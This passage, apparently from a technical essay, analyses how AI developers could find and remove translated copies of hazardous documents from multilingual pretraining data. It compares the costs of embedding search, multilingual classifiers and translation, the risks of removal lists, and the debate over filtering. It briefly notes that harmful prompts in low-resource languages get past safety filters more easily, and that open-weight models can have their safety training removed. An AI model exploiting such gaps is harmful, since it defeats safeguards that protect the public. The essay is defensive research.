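| Qwen3.5 9B | Other mysteries | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

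Models can benefit from text that string matching would miss. Part of Olmo's gain on the other mysteries is misleading, though, because the model without duplicates fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten.

The dose is also far too high for a translated copy. The team estimated that 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP task, because 40% of the 0.1% of texts closest to a task were duplicates of it. Across 350 million texts, that rate would give 140,000 duplicates of one task, which is believable for an exercise like sorting a list but not for translations of a particular paper.

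### What the embeddings cost

Two days on eight chips is 384 GPU-hours. Scaled up to 20 terabytes, the embedding step would take

384 × 20,000 ÷ 260 ≈ 30,000 GPU-hours

(Spiesberger and colleagues list the main pretraining corpus as 6.0 terabytes, but 1% of that would be only 60 gigabytes. Its name suggests 6 trillion tokens, which fits their total of 260 gigabytes much better.)

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues report that the whole filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours. That is about a tenth of what the embedding model used, mostly because their corpus had only 550 billion tokens. At four bytes per token, the corpus was 2.2 terabytes, so the filter used about 1,300 GPU-hours per terabyte, compared with about 1,500 for the embedding model.

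Comparing the embeddings takes very little by contrast. For a billion documents and a million removed ones, with 1,024 numbers per embedding and two operations per number, it takes

10⁹ × 10⁶ × 1,024 × 2 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸ operations

Embedding 20 terabytes of text, or about 5 trillion tokens, with a model of about 8 billion parameters takes about 8 × 10²² operations, at two operations per parameter per token. At the speed of Spiesberger and colleagues' run, comparing the embeddings of all the removed documents with those of the corpus would take less than one GPU-hour. Even with 35 million removed documents, as many as the *Deep Ignorance* word list removed, and 4 billion documents in the corpus, the comparisons would take about 110 GPU-hours.

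A developer with a list of the removed documents may therefore not need approximate search. At two bytes per number, the embeddings of a million removed documents take up about 2 gigabytes and fit in one chip's memory. The software can compare each corpus document with the whole list as soon as it has embedded it. Storing the corpus embeddings takes 2 terabytes per billion documents, but it is still worthwhile because the developer can then search for newly removed documents without embedding the corpus again.

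Using a smaller model or embedding less text saves money. The table scales the 30,000 GPU-hours by the number of parameters and tokens, with an assumed average of 1,220 tokens per document, as in the main *Deep Ignorance* corpus.

| What the developer embeds | 8 billion parameters | 0.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All text, once | 30,000 | 2,200 |
| All text, in pieces that overlap by half | 59,000 | 4,400 |
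| The first 300 tokens of each document | 7,300 | 550 |
| Overlapping pieces of the non-English text, if that is 40% of the corpus | 24,000 | 1,800 |

The figures in the right-hand column are optimistic, because small models often use a chip less efficiently. For example, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* needed about 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, which would take under 30 GPU-hours at the embedding model's speed, but the whole run took 2,880 GPU-hours. Much of that time may have gone on other steps, since the run included the word list, which uses ordinary processors.

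Cutting documents into overlapping pieces helps to find partial copies, but it doubles the compute needed for embedding, because the model reads most of the text twice, and it increases the number of comparisons. A 1,000-word document cut into 300-word pieces that start every 150 words gives six pieces. If the removed documents are equally long, there are 36 times as many comparisons, which take about 27 GPU-hours for a billion documents and a million removed ones. Embedding only the first 300 tokens takes much less compute, but it misses a copy that starts further down the page.

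A developer could also use the small model to select the closest 0.1% of the corpus and the large one to check the selection. The check would add only about 30 GPU-hours, but it couldn't recover copies that the small model had ranked too low.

How large these costs are depends on the model being trained. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. If the developer trains on the same text once, embedding it adds

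(parameters of the embedding model) ÷ (3 × parameters of the trained model)

to the training compute. An 8-billion-parameter embedding model adds about 4% for a model with 70 billion parameters, but 39% for one the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*. A 0.6-billion-parameter model adds 0.3% and 3%.

Some developers already search with embeddings, but only in their smaller datasets. *IronLLM* (2026), a family of small language models, used embeddings to look for benchmark questions in its fine-tuning data, but matched runs of five words in its pretraining corpus. This is reasonable if embedding the larger corpus costs too much, but matching words misses translated copies, so they stay in the pretraining data.

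### A hundred thousand false alarms

Suppose a corpus of a billion documents includes 1,000 translated copies, and a search finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other documents. It returns 900 copies and about 100,000 false matches, so its precision is about 0.9%. At one minute per document, a person would need almost 1,700 hours to check all the matches.

Someone building a dataset of translations couldn't use results like these, but a developer removing hazardous text could delete everything the search returns. That would remove only 0.01% of the corpus, compared with 8.42% for the *Deep Ignorance* word list. In a test that included web pages, more than half of the documents the list flagged were harmless, yet filtering with it lowered the average score on four general tests only from 56.1% to 55.5%. Even the most lenient filter in that study removed 0.94% of the main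 corpus, almost a hundred times the share this search would remove.

False matches tend to share a subject with the removed documents, since the texts closest to a removed biology paper are mostly other biology papers. If the corpus has a million non-English biology documents and all the false matches are among them, the developer loses 10% of them. In a language with only a few thousand such documents, a poor embedding model could flag most of them. The developer should therefore count the deletions by language and subject before making them.

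A second check can remove most of the false matches. The table applies the error rates of two judges from Spiesberger and colleagues' study to the 100,900 results. One is Gemini, with its worst false-positive rate, and the other is a smaller model that the team trained to recognise CodeForces duplicates. **The rates come from programming problems, so they are only a rough guide to translations.**

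| Check | Copies kept on the list | False matches left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Gemini | 864 | 5,500 | 14% |
| Trained classifier | 752 | 780 | 49% |

The classifier's precision was 97% in its own test, where a quarter of the pairs were duplicates. Fewer than 1% of the pairs here are duplicates, so the same error rates give much lower precision. The classifier also discards 148 true copies. A developer worried mainly about hazardous text might prefer Gemini's longer list, while one worried about losing science in small languages might prefer the classifier's.

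The false-alarm rate also depends on how many documents the developer has removed, because each page in the corpus is compared with every one of them. If the developer has removed a million documents, the search can make at most about one error per 10 billion comparisons if it is to wrongly flag only one page in 10,000. At a fixed similarity threshold, removing ten times as many documents could produce up to ten times as many false matches. A developer who removes documents as broadly as the *Deep Ignorance* word list does would therefore need a stricter threshold, and would miss more copies.

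## Which defence is worth its cost?

For a developer who trains on web text in many languages, the most worthwhile defence is probably a hazard classifier that works in those languages. Searching for duplicates of removed documents is worth adding where that classifier is weak, but it only finds copies of documents that the English filter has already caught. Dropping all text that looks machine-translated is the least worthwhile. Nobody appears to have compared these defences on one corpus, so this ranking combines separate pieces of evidence.

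The table gives costs for a corpus the size of FineWeb2, which has about 3 trillion tokens in 5 billion documents according to *EngGPT2* (2026). The figures for the classifier and the duplicate search are scaled up from the filtering run in *Deep Ignorance* and the earlier embedding estimates. Their low ends assume a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

| Defence | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
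| Removal by source identifier | Translations in bulk-translated corpora that kept their labels | Copies from the ordinary web | Reading the files once |
| Following declared language versions | Versions that the site itself published and linked | Content farms, reposts, sites without such links | Parsing the raw pages of the removed documents |
| Multilingual hazard classifier | Hazardous pages in languages it handles well, translated or not | Pages in languages it handles badly | 1,300–16,000 GPU-hours |
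| Translating into English, then running the English filter | Most of what the filter would catch in English | Text that the software translates badly | About 750,000 GPU-hours |
| Dropping text that looks machine-translated | Clumsy translations | Good translations | Much of the text in small languages |
| Searching for duplicates of removed documents | Close translations on any site | Summaries, pages with no English original, copies of documents that the English filter missed | 1,300–18,000 GPU-hours and a secure removal list |

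### Two cheap steps

A site that publishes a page in several languages often lists the language and address of each version in the page's code, so that search engines can send German readers to the German page. If the garden centre's pruning guide has these lines, a program can read the addresses from the saved English page and add them to the removal list. This also removes human translations, which the developer wants removed too because they contain the same information. The developer needs the original crawl files, because text extraction discards these lines.

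For bulk-translated corpora, matching translations to their originals by source identifier takes similarly little effort. TransWebEdu's documentation describes no such identifier, but in *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) matched its English documents with their French and Swahili translations to train models on the pairs. A developer could presumably use the same matching to delete the translations of a removed document.

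### Translating the web into English

An English hazard filter can process text in any language if software translates it first. FineTranslations, a dataset Hugging Face released in January 2026, suggests that this is feasible at large scale. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026), it contains over a trillion tokens of text in more than 500 languages alongside English translations. Hugging Face built it mainly to improve translation software, especially from English into less common languages.

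The team started from FineWeb2 and left out languages in which the Bible and Wikipedia supply half or more of the text. About 30% of FineWeb2's 1,868 language-script pairs, or 560, fall below that limit, which is consistent with the count of 500 languages. The team processed up to 50 billion tokens per language, chosen by a quality classifier where one existed and at random elsewhere. Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter language model, then translated documents in chunks of up to 512 tokens, with a sliding window that carried some context from one chunk to the next. Each entry pairs the original chunk with its translation and records where the original is in Common Crawl.

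A developer who trains on FineWeb2 could run their English hazard filter on this dataset's translations, then use the crawl references to delete the originals of whatever it flagged. Nobody appears to have tried this. It would cover only somewhere between a sixth and a third of FineWeb2's tokens, depending on whether the trillion-token figure counts both languages.

FineTranslations can also bring removed documents back into English. If FineWeb2 contains a Spanish copy of a removed document, FineTranslations may contain an English translation of that copy. Ordinary deduplication wouldn't match this translation to the removed original. Models trained on the English side of FineTranslations performed about as well as models trained on FineWeb, so developers have a reason to use it for English training. They should run the hazard filter on it, as on any other English text.

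For the cost of translating everything, the best guide is a smaller project. Sabolčec and colleagues translated a random 0.1% of FineWeb2's 100 largest languages into English, about 5 million documents, with a 32-billion-parameter model. This took about 750 hours on H100 chips, so the whole corpus would take about 750,000. For comparison, training a 70-billion-parameter model once on 3 trillion tokens takes

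6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations

or about 870,000 GPU-hours at an assumed 400 trillion operations per second. Few developers would nearly double their training bill to improve a filter.

The compute needed for translation is falling, though. In Google's *TranslateGemma*, a specialised model with 12 billion parameters translated better than the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on a test covering 55 languages. If compute falls in proportion to model size, a 12-billion-parameter model would need about 280,000 GPU-hours.

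Translation back into English also doesn't restore every term on a word list. Software translating the Spanish brewing paragraph might write "magnetic stirrer" for "stir plate", "specific density" for "specific gravity" and "must" for "wort". Five of the eight listed terms would then match, which is enough to escalate the document.

### Teaching a classifier other languages

Sabolčec and colleagues translated so little text because they needed translations only for training. They scored the translations with English quality classifiers, then trained a small network to predict those scores from embeddings of the untranslated documents, so the finished classifier needs no translation. In languages outside its training data, it still rated encyclopedia-like text above ordinary web pages, but its scores were lower overall. A hazard filter built this way would therefore need a separate threshold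 for each language. The researchers suggest extending the method to other filters, such as toxicity filters.

A random sample works less well for hazardous documents because they are rare. If one in 10,000 were hazardous, a sample of 5 million would contain 500, or five per language. A developer would do better to translate known hazardous English examples into the other languages, along with harmless examples on the same subjects.

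Developers of chatbot safety classifiers already do this. *Opir* (2026) describes small classifiers trained on translations in 23 languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* used translation software with instructions on script and politeness for each language, so that the translations would sound as if a native speaker had written them. A classifier for finding machine-translated copies would probably work better if it were also trained on some clumsy translations from older software, since many of the copies will look like that.

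Languages with little text are the weak point. *CREST* (2025) notes that harmful prompts in these languages get past safety filters more easily, and that many tests cover few or none of them. These results concern short prompts, but a similar pattern is likely in web documents.

### When is duplicate search worth adding?

A hazard classifier that worked perfectly in every language would make duplicate search unnecessary, because it would flag the Spanish copy whether or not anyone had found the English original. The one advantage of duplicate search is that it only has to match the Spanish text to an English document the filter has already flagged, which is easier than detecting a hazard in Spanish.

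Of all translated copies, the share that duplicate search catches and the classifier misses is

*e* × *s* × (1 − *c*)

Here *e* is the share of copies whose English originals the English filter caught, *s* is the share of those copies that the search finds, and *c* is the share of them that the classifier catches. This assumes that the search and the classifier fail independently within a language. The table uses *e* = 0.9. **All the numbers are invented.**

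| Languages | Classifier catches (*c*) | Search finds (*s*) | Extra copies caught, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well supported | 95% | 95% | 43 |
| Partly supported | 60% | 80% | 288 |
| Poorly supported | 20% | 30% | 216 |

The search adds little in the best-supported languages and most in the middle row, where the classifier is unreliable but the embeddings still work fairly well. In the last row the classifier misses far more, but the search also performs badly, because both depend on models trained on little text in those languages. In practice *c* may be higher for copies of removed documents than for hazardous pages in general, since the English filter probably catches the most obvious cases. This would make the search less useful than a classifier's overall miss rate suggests.

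Running both defences needn't take twice as much compute. Sabolčec and colleagues keep their embedding model fixed and train only a small network on top of it, so a developer could compute the embeddings once and use them for the search as well. But both defences could then miss a text with a misleading embedding. Their embedding models also weren't chosen for matching translations, so the developer should first test how well they do it.

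The search can also measure how many translated copies the classifier misses, which may be more useful than the extra deletions. A developer could search a sample of the corpus for translations of removed documents, have people confirm the matches, and run the classifier on them. The share it flags in each language is an estimate of *c*. The estimate would leave out copies the search can't find, but it would show which languages need more work, and the copies the classifier missed could become new training examples.

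Translation can serve as a second check. Suppose the developer sets the multilingual classifier's thresholds low enough to flag 1% of the corpus, or 50 million documents. Translating only those documents and running the English filter on them would take about 7,500 GPU-hours, instead of 750,000 for the whole corpus. This would keep many harmless pages that the classifier had flagged from being removed, but it couldn't catch hazardous pages that had scored below the thresholds.

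### Dropping machine translations altogether

A filter meant to remove all machine-translated text would tend to delete the garbled copies and keep the accurate ones, from which a model could learn the most. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) reports that good machine translations remain hard to tell from human ones. For detectors based on language models, ease of detection was related to translation quality. Detectors worked much better on unfamiliar text when given 300 tokens at a time instead of single sentences, but good translations were still hard to detect.

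The losses would also fall mainly on small languages. If 60% of a language's web text is machine-translated and a detector flags 70% of that, the developer loses 42% of the text to remove what may be only a handful of hazardous pages. Some developers pay to create machine-translated text for these languages, and even poor text may be worth keeping. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that with enough compute, training on unfiltered Common Crawl text can beat training on text selected for quality. That result isn't specific to machine translation, but it weakens the argument that removing machine-translated text improves the model anyway.

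A narrow version of this defence, which deletes only pages made with translation plug-ins, is more sensible. Rules that detect these plug-ins need few resources, and most of the pages they delete have an original elsewhere.

### The danger of a removal list

Searching for duplicates requires a record of the removed documents. If the record contains their full texts, anyone who steals it has a collection of hazardous documents they can use immediately. A list of web addresses is nearly as dangerous if the pages are still online. The risk is greatest when the filter is precise. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* removed 35 million documents, most of them probably harmless, so a record of them would be little help in finding the hazardous ones. A record of ten thousand documents chosen by an accurate classifier would be much more useful to a thief, because most of them would be hazardous.

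Hiding the removed set may also achieve little if other parts of the filtering pipeline are public. O'Brien and colleagues filtered a public corpus, so anyone with the same filter could reproduce the set.

Embeddings are not anonymous, even though they are only numbers. Someone who has the embedding model can embed a document and check whether it is on the list, or embed a whole web crawl and find every page that is on the list. An embedding may also reveal much of the text. A 300-word piece of English takes up about 1,800 bytes, and an embedding of 1,024 numbers at two bytes each takes up 2,048, so it has room for nearly everything in the piece, although embedding models aren't designed to preserve every detail. An attacker could embed millions of ordinary texts and train a second model to turn embeddings back into text. Embeddings of overlapping pieces of a long document would probably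 reveal more than a single embedding of the whole document, but a developer needs them to find partial copies.

Developers could instead share fingerprints of the documents they remove, so that one developer's removals protect the others. The usual fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text that nobody can turn back into the text. Changing a single letter changes the whole code, so hashes can't find translations, and neither can MinHash fingerprints. Any fingerprint that matches a translation has to preserve some of the text's meaning, which the list is supposed to hide.

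Hashing the crawl identifiers wouldn't help much either. The identifiers are public, so anyone could hash all 2.16 billion in the October archive and see which match. A trusted organisation could hold the list and check other developers' corpora against it, but those developers would then have to reveal their corpora. Stella Biderman, who leads the research group EleutherAI and worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data. She attributes this to competition and copyright risk.

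A shared list would also give whoever controls it considerable influence. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, warns that filtering public data can shape other developers' models without those developers knowing. If several companies applied the same secret list, a wrongly listed document would disappear from all their models, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Sharing a trained multilingual classifier instead avoids some of these problems, because each developer can run it privately and nobody has to hand over the removed documents. A thief could still use the classifier to identify hazardous pages, but would have to search for them.

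### Does filtering pay in the first place?

Removing translated copies can be worth the effort only if removing the English documents is. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, argued on X that filtering training data was the wrong choice for chemical and biological weapons. He grants that filtering is appealing because a model that lacks the knowledge can't reveal it to someone who bypasses its safeguards or steals its weights. But Anthropic found that removing only specific weapons information had relatively small effects. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and Wei thinks making it work would probably mean removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would be much less useful to scientists. He also expects models to rely increasingly on tools to do their own research. Anthropic prefers classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

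A *Deep Ignorance* researcher, speaking personally, replied that Wei's account leaves out the details needed to judge it. The researcher asked whether Anthropic filtered with a simple word list or in several stages, and whether it replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones on similar subjects. In the *Deep Ignorance* project, replacing deleted documents with extra general biology prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge. The researcher also asked whether Anthropic tested with textbook questions or practical tasks, and whether it ran these experiments at all or extrapolated from simpler ones.

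Anthropic's published experiment doesn't settle the matter. Chen and colleagues reported a one-third reduction with no significant loss on harmless tests, but that reduction was only 2.9 percentage points, which someone else could fairly call small. Wei doesn't specify whether he means this experiment or later ones.

Evidence from other models is mixed too. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, and that it could tolerate some labelling errors given enough training compute, but their models were all small. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a finding that one form of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It also lists filtering across languages as an open problem, and says it is unclear whether models that learn more from each example need more extensive filtering. If they do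 need it, a few missed translations would matter more.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different products in mind. Anthropic runs its models on its own servers, where it can screen every request. The reply points out that an open-weight model has no such protection, because anyone can run it privately and remove its safety training. Keeping knowledge out of the weights is therefore one of the few safeguards that stay with the model. Wei's argument about search also applies here, since users can give a filtered open-weight model the missing information through a search tool. But they then have to find that information, which is harder when it is scattered over many documents.

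The reply also proposes a compromise for closed models. A developer could train a model on filtered data and release it to the public, then train a second version further on the removed documents and offer it to registered scientists. This requires the developer to keep the full text of those documents, with all the security risks of a removal list. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes another way to produce two versions, by confining the hazardous knowledge to a small set of parameters that the developer can delete before release.

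A developer who plans to release a multilingual model's weights has the strongest reason to look for translated copies. Deleting a Spanish copy from the training data achieves much less for a closed model with web search, because the model may be able to open the same page when a user asks.
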